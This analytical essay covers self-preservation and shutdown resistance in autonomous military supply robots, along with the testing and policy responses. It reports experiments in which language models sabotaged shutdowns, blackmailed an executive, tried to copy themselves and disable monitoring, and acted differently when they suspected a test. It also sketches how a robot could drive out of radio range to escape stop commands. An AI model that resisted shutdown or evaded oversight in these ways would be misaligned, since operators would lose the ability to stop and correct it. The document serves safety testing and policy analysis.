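In CoinRun, the agent chased the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. For the supply vehicle, 2% of 10,000 simulated trips would be 200 trips on which obeying and staying operational conflict, which would take little effort to simulate. But the percentage doesn't carry over directly. An agent that had to find cheese in a maze kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the researchers let the cheese appear across quite a large area. Similarly, training on 200 trips where the vehicle has to halt under drones might teach it to do that but leave it just as unwilling to power down for good.

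Ordinary training also gives too little weight to rare conflicts. Suppose they occur on 1% of trips, and a vehicle that puts survival first loses 100 points on each of them. Its average score is then only one point below the best possible, so a program that stops training within a point of the best score will leave the fault in place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an alternative based on regret, the gap between the best score available in a situation and the score the agent got. A program that minimises the largest regret has to close the 100-point gap in these conflicts.

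The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately optimises for the average case, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the ideal policy. These methods can only use situations that the simulator can produce, so someone still has to think to include an order to power down.

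More capability doesn't repair a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that predicts the results of its actions and then scores them. If the scoring is systematically wrong, better prediction may make things worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently. A vehicle that has learned to stay operational above all else is fairly harmless while it has little information about its operator. With a good map of radio coverage, it can find a valley where a command to shut down won't reach it.

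### Survival that nobody wrote

At a workshop in March 2008, Arkin, whose case for robots without self-preservation appears earlier, ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who also spoke there, replied that chess machines could be dangerous too. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that a robot whose only goal is to play chess can't play once it is unplugged, so preventing this serves its goal if it can foresee and prevent it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, since nothing in its goal counts against murder.

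This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) lists self-protection, resources, efficiency and self-improvement as goals that capable systems would share. It calls them drives because they are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". On this argument, a chess robot could accept being unplugged, but only if someone had counteracted its drive to protect itself.

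The wording of the goal greatly affects how much reason a vehicle has to avoid being stopped. Suppose its goal is to make 40 deliveries, and the operator stops it after 20 and sends a replacement. The vehicle falls 20 deliveries short. If the goal is instead that the soldiers receive 40 loads, the replacement can bring the rest and the goal is still met. Omohundro expects that a system with many copies would still usually protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs. But even if the vehicle expects the replacement to deliver only 15 of the remaining 20 loads, being stopped leaves the goal five loads short instead of 20. Counting loads received instead of loads carried therefore gives the vehicle a much weaker reason to avoid being stopped.

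According to Omohundro, a beaten military system would also rather accept changes that preserve some of its goals than be completely destroyed, so an enemy might be able to bargain with it. A captured supply vehicle can't negotiate, but a more capable robot might, which is one more reason to define its survival as continued operation under its own side's control.

### Military pressure for autonomy

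Omohundro's 2014 paper, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, explains that people would build such systems because military and economic competition rewards speed and humans are slow. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems are imminent*, which draws on the same paper, gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, where reacting faster can save lives. He cites a 2010 US Air Force report that expected humans to be the weakest link in many systems by 2030, and a 2011 Defense Department report that set full autonomy as the ultimate goal for ground-based weapons.

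He expected very powerful autonomous systems within about a decade. Ukraine's supply vehicles show that this was too early for ground robots. The pressure to make them autonomous is real, but in Ukraine it comes largely from jamming, which operators can't overcome by reacting faster. Jamming, too, leaves a robot to decide alone whether to go on.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed part of the argument mathematically. Suppose the vehicle is at a junction, where it can stop for good or drive on to one of three villages of its choice. Only the end point affects its score. If an outsider who doesn't know which end point scores best gives each of the four a random score between 0 and 1, stopping scores highest one time in four, so driving on is best for three-quarters of the possible reward functions.

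The proof depends on a symmetry. In any set of scores where stopping is best, swapping the score for stopping with the score for one of the three villages makes driving on best. Each set of scores that favours stopping therefore has three counterparts that favour driving on. The same kind of symmetry exists in many environments where someone can shut the agent down or destroy it, because a stopped agent has one future instead of several.

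The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it as

power = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (best achievable score from here − reward for already being here)

The average is over the possible reward functions, and γ is the discount factor. In the simplest case, an agent in a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one random score, while an agent that can choose between two end points has 2/3, the average of the better of two random scores. With three end points it would be 3/4. If γ is zero, the agent looks only one step ahead, and the two choices at the junction are equal. The tendency therefore depends on foresight, which is one reason to expect it to be stronger in more capable systems.

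The result applies only to optimal policies, which always take the best action, in a world with a finite number of states that the agent can observe. "Most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, but designers don't choose theirs at random. A reward function that favours authorised stops is in the minority, but nothing in the theorem prevents a designer from writing one. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. They do conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources to the detriment of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises them for suggesting this without extended argument.

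Trained policies are rarely optimal, and one chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that it learned one of them. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. This connects the theorem to the table of stop commands above, because if training never includes an order to power down for good, the rewards don't determine how the agent's goal treats that order, and most of the goals that fit them favour continuing to run.

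### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks which choices a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires would probably make. He finds no general bias towards survival. In a one-off decision between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. He does find that the agent would have three weaker biases: towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and making choices that leave it more options later.

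He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people, but few try to become billionaires because trying takes time and may fail. His example of an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible is much like the supply vehicle. Gathering resources or improving its own software would only delay the delivery.

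This is a good reply to the idea that a delivery robot would try to take over the world, but it is less reassuring to an operator with a stop button. A stopped vehicle has no more choices to make, so the bias towards keeping later choices open will often favour continuing to run. Gallow says this bias may overlap with survival in particular decisions, and whether to obey a stop command looks like one of them.

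Other philosophers have mostly narrowed the claim further. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to Gallow's point and add that an AI system might want power only weakly, much as a state can seek power without destroying its neighbours. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even the bias towards keeping present desires that Gallow accepts, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. These arguments don't establish how strong the tendency is in a trained machine, which has to be tested by experiment.

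### Language models that resisted shutdown

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, August 2026), an engineering article, reviews the main experiments. Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 with one. When Palisade made the instructions clearer and stronger in October 2025, resistance fell but didn't disappear in most models, and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time.

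Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025 put 16 models from several companies into a fictional firm, each with a business task and access to the firm's emails. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut the model down that day. Several models threatened to expose him. An instruction not to blackmail anyone made the threats rarer but didn't stop them. The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful options, and they hadn't seen such behaviour in real use.

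Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 by giving it a strongly worded goal and messages suggesting that the company would soon replace it. The model tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Without the strong wording, attempts to disable the monitoring fell below 1%. According to Chin, Apollo describes these as tests of what the model can do rather than what it tends to do.

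Chin reasonably treats the agreement between three laboratories as a reason to take the pattern seriously. It shows that the behaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is, since every scenario set a goal against a shutdown or replacement. The article also needs some care as a source, because Chin first reports that Claude and Gemini models complied with Palisade's shutdown almost every time, and later that they showed the lowest compliance. The first claim is probably right, because it agrees better with Google DeepMind's summary of the same work.

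### Unclear instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why the models resisted shutdown. The team built a close version of Palisade's test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next move would trigger it.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown is coming, with no instruction about it | 7% |
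| Allow the shutdown if it comes | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7% is less alarming than it looks beside Chin's statement that Gemini nearly always complied, because the two figures measure different things. Palisade counted successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind also counted a model that tried to hand in its answers early, as many employees would if warned that the power was about to go off.

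With the clear instructions, o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs per condition. The team concludes that the models had been unsure which instruction took priority. The shutdown would have kept them from finishing a task that the same user had set.

The test in the last row of the table separates survival as a means from survival for its own sake. Once the task was over, the models had nothing left to protect except their own operation, and they shut down every time. The main evidence for a survival drive is Palisade's finding that models resisted more when told they would never run again. Google DeepMind told its models that they would be wiped and replaced, and saw no resistance when the instructions were clear. The team doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival, but thinks this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

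A commenter on the write-up raised the serious objection that a model which prevents a shutdown to finish its task is doing just what Omohundro predicted. The commenter added that an instruction can override this reasoning without removing it, and that nobody can write an instruction for every case. A team member replied that protecting one task in one situation is different from learning in training to preserve itself in general, and that the experiment gives no evidence that the model had learned general self-preservation.

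For a robot's operator, this disagreement matters less than the practical result, which is that the order of priority has to be explicit. Even then, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that upper limit, an army that sends 10,000 stop commands could still see around 30 ignored. Google DeepMind also found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than its own, so robots can behave differently when the same rule is worded in two sensible ways.

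### Role-play and ordinary task pursuit

Some models may treat the shutdown as part of a game. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply in the version that told it to allow the shutdown, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the message was part of the real challenge. If it was treating the shutdown as a puzzle, we can infer little from its behaviour about what it would do on a road.

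Anthropic's results complicate this. Claude resorted to blackmail more often when its reasoning treated the scenario as real. Chin reports that training on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI later cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that recent Claude models score at or near zero. Stories would plausibly help if a model partly acts out characters it has read about, but the training combined stories with principles, so the result can't show whether models do this. In either case, a robot acting out the part of a machine fighting for its life is no safer for the people near it than one that fights for another reason.

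Palisade suggests a more ordinary explanation, which does not require the robot to value its own survival. Developers train models on maths and coding problems by rewarding correct final answers, and this may also teach a model to get around obstacles, including a shutdown.

The same habit could cause trouble even where no shutdown is involved. For example, a supply vehicle scored on the number of loads its own log lists as delivered might learn to alter the log. Removing survival entirely from the vehicle's objective would not prevent this.

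Chin is less convincing about what happens after developers train away one bad behaviour. He cites a July 2026 update in which Anthropic's researchers found four other problems, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud, and infers that the motive behind the first behaviour also caused these. But helping a user commit fraud doesn't protect the model or its goal in any obvious way, so the four problems may have separate causes.

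### A robot dog and a red button

Palisade Research also ran its test on a robot. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a robot dog that patrolled a room under the control of a language model, which received images from the dog's camera. Pressing a large red button in the room would shut the dog down on its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it took steps to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and in 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

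With only ten trials, a result of three out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the experiment can't show whether a physical body makes any difference. It does show a design flaw, because the red button only worked through software that the model could change. A separate cut-off circuit avoids this problem.

Other people can check such results with little effort. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a project in which one participant had a week to try to reproduce Palisade's original setup. An army that wants to put a language model into a robot could set aside a week for the same kind of check.

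### Language models in military robots

None of the published shutdown tests seems to involve a military robot, so their rates can't be assumed to apply to one. Most of Ukraine's ground robots follow preset paths, which leave a language model nothing to decide. In the triage studies for DARPA's In the Moment programme, language models only chose between written options. Palisade's test of a robot dog patrolling a room is probably the closest experiment so far.

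A language model's ability to avoid a stop command depends on its role. If it only advises an operator, it can at worst give slanted advice. If it picks destinations and a conventional planner drives, it could send the vehicle somewhere stop commands can't reach it. If it also has access to the robot's own software, as in the robot dog, it may be able to interfere with the stop itself. Buyers should therefore ask what the model decides and what it can change, which matters more than whether the robot is advertised as using AI.

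Chin writes that an agent needs a goal, a threat to that goal and the opportunity to act on the threat, and that the agent's builder controls all three. On a battlefield the enemy supplies the threats, but the builder still controls the goal and the opportunities. Chin recommends restricting the tools an agent can use unsupervised and advises against tasks that it can only finish by blocking human oversight. People at war give orders that come close to being such tasks, such as an order to get the ammunition through whatever happens.

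### Whether writing survival down makes it worse

If capable robots will have some reason to survive anyway, a designer might as well limit that reason and write it down where an inspector can read it. Gros (2009), in *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems*, describes a suitable approach in which the designer lists a few survival variables, such as battery state, and the system tries to keep each within a set range.

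Suppose the vehicle loses 2 points for every percentage point its battery is below 30%. At 20%, it can gain 20 points by charging. At 50%, it gains nothing by charging or by operating for another hour. Powering it down at 50% therefore loses it no points, whereas a vehicle with a bonus of 2 points an hour would lose 2 points for every hour it might have run. The limit only helps if the list of survival variables is short and physical. Gros counts a chess program's chance of winning as its one survival variable, and a designer who follows that example makes the whole mission part of the robot's survival.

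The opposing argument is that any extra reason to keep running can be enough to make a vehicle disobey a stop command. Suppose ignoring the command gains the vehicle 60 points from its mission, and training has made obedience worth 80. The vehicle obeys by a margin of 20 points. A survival value that subtracts 30 points for stopping is smaller than either figure, but it lowers the value of obeying to 50, so the vehicle disobeys. In a learned system, nobody knows how large the margin is.

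A written survival value can also give inspectors false confidence. If a robot hides too much, an inspector may blame the survival weight in the specification and lower it, even though the hiding comes from the mission reward or a habit learned in training.

The limit on a written value may also be lost in training. Langosco and colleagues looked inside their CoinRun agent, which had one part that estimated how good each situation was and another that chose the moves. The first part gave the highest value to standing at the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall passable, the second part sent the agent straight through it all 114 times the agent got there. The reward was for the coin and the estimate favoured the wall, but the agent ran right, so an inspector who knew only the reward and the estimate would have wrongly predicted its behaviour.

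Whether to specify a survival value therefore depends on whether the robot's behaviour follows what someone wrote. A planner that adds up written scores does follow it, so an explicit, limited survival value that doesn't count an authorised stop as a loss seems clearly better than leaving survival to emerge from the mission. In a learned policy, limiting the reward doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will be limited. No published experiment seems to have trained the same capable agent with and without a survival value and compared how often each version resists a stop, so the effect is unknown.

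If the robot carries a language model, the cautious design keeps survival out of the model's instructions and training and leaves it in the conventional route-planning software. The model can choose which village to deliver to, and the route planner determines how much risk the trip justifies. An unfinished delivery still gives the model a reason to survive, so its instructions must rank the stop command above the task.

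## Testing and approving the specification

A robot controlled by a language model may keep driving after a stop command, even if its instructions rank that command above the task. Someone has to check for this before an army relies on the robot. No published standard seems to cover survival values in particular, so a reviewer has to build a procedure from the known ways they fail. It makes sense to read the specification first, then decide what counts as a loss, then find the points where the robot changes course, and only then run trials. The first three steps are done on paper, take few resources, and help the tester choose which trials to run.

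### Finding every reward for staying in operation

The reviewer starts by listing every term that rewards continued operation. Some do so directly, such as a penalty for losing the vehicle or a bonus for each hour of service. Indirect rewards are harder to find. They include points for deliveries the robot has yet to make, a bonus for returning to the depot, and a fault counter that logs every shutdown as a breakdown. A training program also rewards continued operation if it ends the simulated trip when the robot is stopped, because the robot then loses the points it could have earned afterwards.

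A reviewer can find most of these terms by writing two imaginary mission logs and running both through the scoring code. The logs are identical until an authorised operator powers the robot down an hour early in the second. If the first log scores 130 and the second 92, the robot loses 38 points for obeying. The reviewer can then trace the loss to its sources, perhaps 30 points to an unfinished delivery, 6 to an hourly bonus and 2 to the fault counter. The team can remove the 8 points from the bonus and the fault counter, and decide how the stop command will take priority over the 30 for the delivery. For a trained robot, the check shows only what training rewarded, which may differ from what the robot learned.

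### Deciding what counts as a loss

Destruction and capture by the enemy should count as losses, while an authorised stop or a repair shouldn't. An ordered sacrifice is less obvious, but the commander who gives the order has presumably already weighed the vehicle's value, so the robot has no reason to weigh it again.

The reviewer also has to check which signal the software uses to detect a loss. If the code records a loss whenever the motor controller stops responding, it can't distinguish a robot hit by a missile from one switched off by a mechanic, and the specification's careful definition of loss has no effect.

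### Locating the switching points

A reviewer can calculate the danger levels at which a hand-written planner will turn back, but a tester has to find them by experiment for a trained robot. The tester might raise the simulated danger from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points, run 50 trips at each of the 21 levels, and record how often the vehicle turns back. A simulator can handle these 1,050 runs. Officers can then review the results and object if the vehicle turns back at 15% danger.

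A second search can reveal whether the stop command is a constraint or can be outweighed by a valuable enough load. The tester orders a halt with a load worth 100 points, then 1,000, then 10,000. If the vehicle obeys the first two orders and ignores the third, the command is not a constraint, even if the requirements document lists it as one. Obedience at every tested value is encouraging but not proof, since a trained network may respond unpredictably to loads far more valuable than any in its training.

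### Seven conflicts to test

The trials should concentrate on situations in which survival, the mission and the operator's orders favour different actions.

| Conflict | What the tester does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in mid-mission | Orders a halt at random points, some just short of the delivery | The robot finishes the delivery first or responds late |
| Stop when danger is highest | Orders a halt in the open with drones overhead | It drives to cover |
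| Lost contact | Jams the link without warning | It departs from its default or stays out of range after the jamming ends |
| False stop from an enemy | Mixes forged and replayed orders with real ones | It obeys a fake or begins to refuse real orders |
| Power-down after success | Orders a shutdown with no work left | It delays or starts a new task |
| Order to sacrifice the robot | Sends it down a mined road ahead of an ambulance | It stalls, reports a false fault or takes a safer road |
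| Update that changes its goals | Announces and installs a lower survival weight | It blocks or reverses the update, or obeys fewer stops afterwards |

Each trial needs a matching control trial in which nobody sends the order. Without it, the tester would count a vehicle as obeying even if it would have turned back anyway.

The tester also has to define success before the test. A vehicle that halts in the open on command has passed, even if the drones then destroy it. A team that penalizes the loss and retrains the vehicle will teach the next version to disobey.

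Some failures happen before anyone sends an order. The team can look for them by training two copies of the robot, stopping one on a quarter of its trips and never stopping the other, and then comparing their routes. If the copy that was stopped uses the valley out of radio range more often, it has learned to avoid its operator, even if it obeyed every order that reached it.

The test with forged stop orders should run long enough that the robot might start ignoring all stop orders. Fifty forged orders followed by one genuine order would be enough. Orders from a captured control station carry a valid key, so for these the tester should instead measure how quickly the unit can cancel the key.

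Powering down after success is the easiest of the seven tests, and the language models that Google DeepMind tested passed it every time. A robot that fails it probably has a survival value that someone overlooked, but one that passes may still resist being stopped while it is working.

At $24,000 a vehicle, 300 live tests of sacrifice would cost $7.2 million, so most tests would have to use a simulator or dummy mines that the robot's sensors can't tell from real ones. A robot can also fail by obeying too readily, so the tester should include orders from people without authority, and an order to drive a burning ammunition carrier into a crowd, which the robot's legal constraints should block.

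The team has to run update trials both with and without advance notice, because a robot that plans with a language model might read about the change in its messages and act on it. After installing the new software, the team has to repeat the other six tests, because a lower survival weight could make the vehicle take more risks on the road and also change how it responds to a stop command.

### What a clean record proves

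Suppose the robot refuses each stop command with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no refusals in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the refusal rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a refusal, the 95% upper confidence bound on the refusal rate is about 1%. A robot that refused one stop command in a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 trials without refusing. An army that had 200 such robots and stopped each of them once a day could expect two refusals a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a refusal, or about 4,700 with one refusal.

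These figures assume that every trial adds information, and many don't:

| What the 300 trials were | Trials that count | Upper bound on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 300 independent stops that the robot had a reason to resist | 300 | 1.0% |
| The same, but in 240 of them the robot would have stopped anyway | 60 | 4.9% |
| An equal share for each of the seven conflicts | About 43 per conflict | 6.7% for any one conflict |
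| Ten repeats of 30 scenarios, with repeats always ending alike | 30 | 9.5% |

A team can also get a clean record by repeating the test until it passes. Suppose it restarts the count after every refusal, each time with a software fix that does nothing, so the true refusal rate stays at 1%. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of reaching 300 without a refusal, so within 20 attempts the team has a 63% chance of getting a perfect run to report. The reviewer therefore needs to see the failed attempts as well.

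Bad cases may also be more common in combat than in the trials. Suppose a robot always refuses a stop order that arrives while drones are overhead and it is carrying urgent ammunition. If that combination occurs in one test in a thousand, the robot has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a refusal. If it occurs in one stop in five at the front, the robot will refuse 20% of its stop orders. The bound was correct for the mix of situations in the test, but the enemy partly determines the mix on the battlefield.

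Finally, advanced models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Claude seems to have done so in Anthropic's blackmail study of June 2025, where it made threats more often when its reasoning treated the scenario as real. A robot that behaves better when it judges that it is being tested could pass 3,000 trials, and the resulting bound of 0.1% would apply only to tests. A simple trained policy does not recognise tests, but it can still behave differently in a simulator if the simulator differs from the road, for example because its position signal never drifts.

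A partial remedy is to send unannounced stop commands during real supply runs, at points where a pause endangers nobody. A fleet could go through thousands of these tests in a few months, though none would take place at the moment of greatest danger.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It doesn't mention self-preservation. It uses the word "survivability" only for resistance to cyberattack and for a performance requirement that some programmes lack.

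The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the supply vehicle. If an American unit switched its robots between supply runs and machine-gun work, as the Ukrainian commander did, the directive would cover them only while they were armed, even though their survival weight stayed the same.

For armed systems, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, an analysis of unexpected behaviour, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for an urgent military need.

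The directive comes closest to addressing self-preservation in an exemption from that review. The three officials don't have to approve an operator-supervised weapon that defends a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel against materiel targets, such as an incoming drone. They would still have to approve a robot that could decide for itself to shoot at soldiers in its own defence. This distinction is reasonable, because a survival value is dangerous mostly when it can justify force against people.

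The directive also includes the principle that AI must be "governable", which the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. The principle calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". But an operator who sees families on the road may need to stop a robot that is behaving as its designers intended. The principle also calls only for the ability to deactivate a robot, so a working off switch seems to satisfy it even if the robot has learned to drive where the signal doesn't reach.

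The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, treats jamming, spoofing and poor communications as possible causes of failure, which supports testing for lost contact and false stops. But it defines reducing failures as reducing unintended engagements, meaning force against the wrong people or objects. The 2012 version had the same aim. A robot that ignored a halt and drove on without firing wouldn't count as an unintended engagement, so a reviewer has to record refused stops separately.

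The directive's rules on updates are more helpful. After the first operational tests, the military must test later changes to check that critical safety features haven't degraded. A weapon whose algorithms differ substantially from the approved version needs a new senior review. The directive leaves open whether a new survival weight counts as a substantial difference. A programme could avoid having to settle this by listing obedience to stop commands among the critical safety features, so that later changes would have to be tested for their effect on it.

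Critics want much more than better tests. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

### Changes in American policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). This is the directive's first fixed schedule for revision, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The new version was due in early September but still wasn't public late that month, as IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reported. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends using the update to tighten the definitions, because different groups mean different things by "autonomous weapons".

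The memorandum doesn't mention self-preservation either, but two of its definitions are relevant to it. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which would include stopping a robot that is working as designed. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and a survival weight is one way to do that.

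Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer would therefore need official permission to keep a remote shut-off for its robots. The memorandum appeared during a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted a contractual assurance that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, according to WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

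The Pentagon had already revised its guidance on choosing targets in April, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the new text, in which the Pentagon envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. If the monitored systems are introduced, much of the human's job will be stopping them, so a robot's tendency to resist being stopped will matter more than it does when a person starts every action.

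Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In December, Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reported that work had moved on to near-term deadlines. The command's organisers plan to choose robots by results. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", they wrote in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

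Choosing robots by their competition results can have the same effect as a training reward. If the competitions score deliveries and surviving vehicles but never include a stop command, a design that is slow to obey loses no points and may even score higher. The organisers could prevent this by issuing stop commands without warning and disqualifying any robot that ignores one.

Existing programmes don't always follow the department's current guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more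 than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But refusals that happen once in a thousand orders are likely to appear only after deployment, so a programme without monitoring would probably miss them. The office responsible for teaching the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February.

### The talks in Geneva

The international negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The negotiating countries have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). They decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

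In September 2026, government experts met to finish the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported on 4 September that the two countries had put the outcome in doubt. The experts agreed on a text only after American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the final day. According to IANS, citing the Washington Post, the diplomats removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that humans review targets identified by AI. Human Rights Watch said the text had also lost its references to design and development. It kept the statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement.

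The cuts make the text less able to address survival values. A designer who can't say when a robot will turn back, or whether it will halt on command, would have struggled to call it predictable. The text also no longer mentions design, which is when someone chooses the survival weight.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, said the parties would decide at the end whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture.

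About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal treaty negotiations. Ukraine, whose ground robots have more combat experience than most, was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

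The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban any that humans can't meaningfully control (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). That ban could cover a robot that evades stop commands, whether its makers gave it a survival goal or it acquired one in training.

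States that prefer existing law to a new treaty can point out that the laws of war already apply to these weapons. An army that sends an armed robot past a hospital is already bound by distinction, proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions. Those duties might well require a working stop command, but they don't specify how reliable it has to be. One army could accept 300 clean trials while another, applying the same law, demanded 3,000.

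A new instrument could set such a figure, though press accounts of the talks mention neither a proposal to do so nor a provision on a robot's self-preservation. The experts have until 2028. Some observers and former military officials think states should prepare for a process outside the convention, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. Negotiating outside it would free supporters of a treaty from the consensus rule, but the countries that objected in Geneva could decline to sign.
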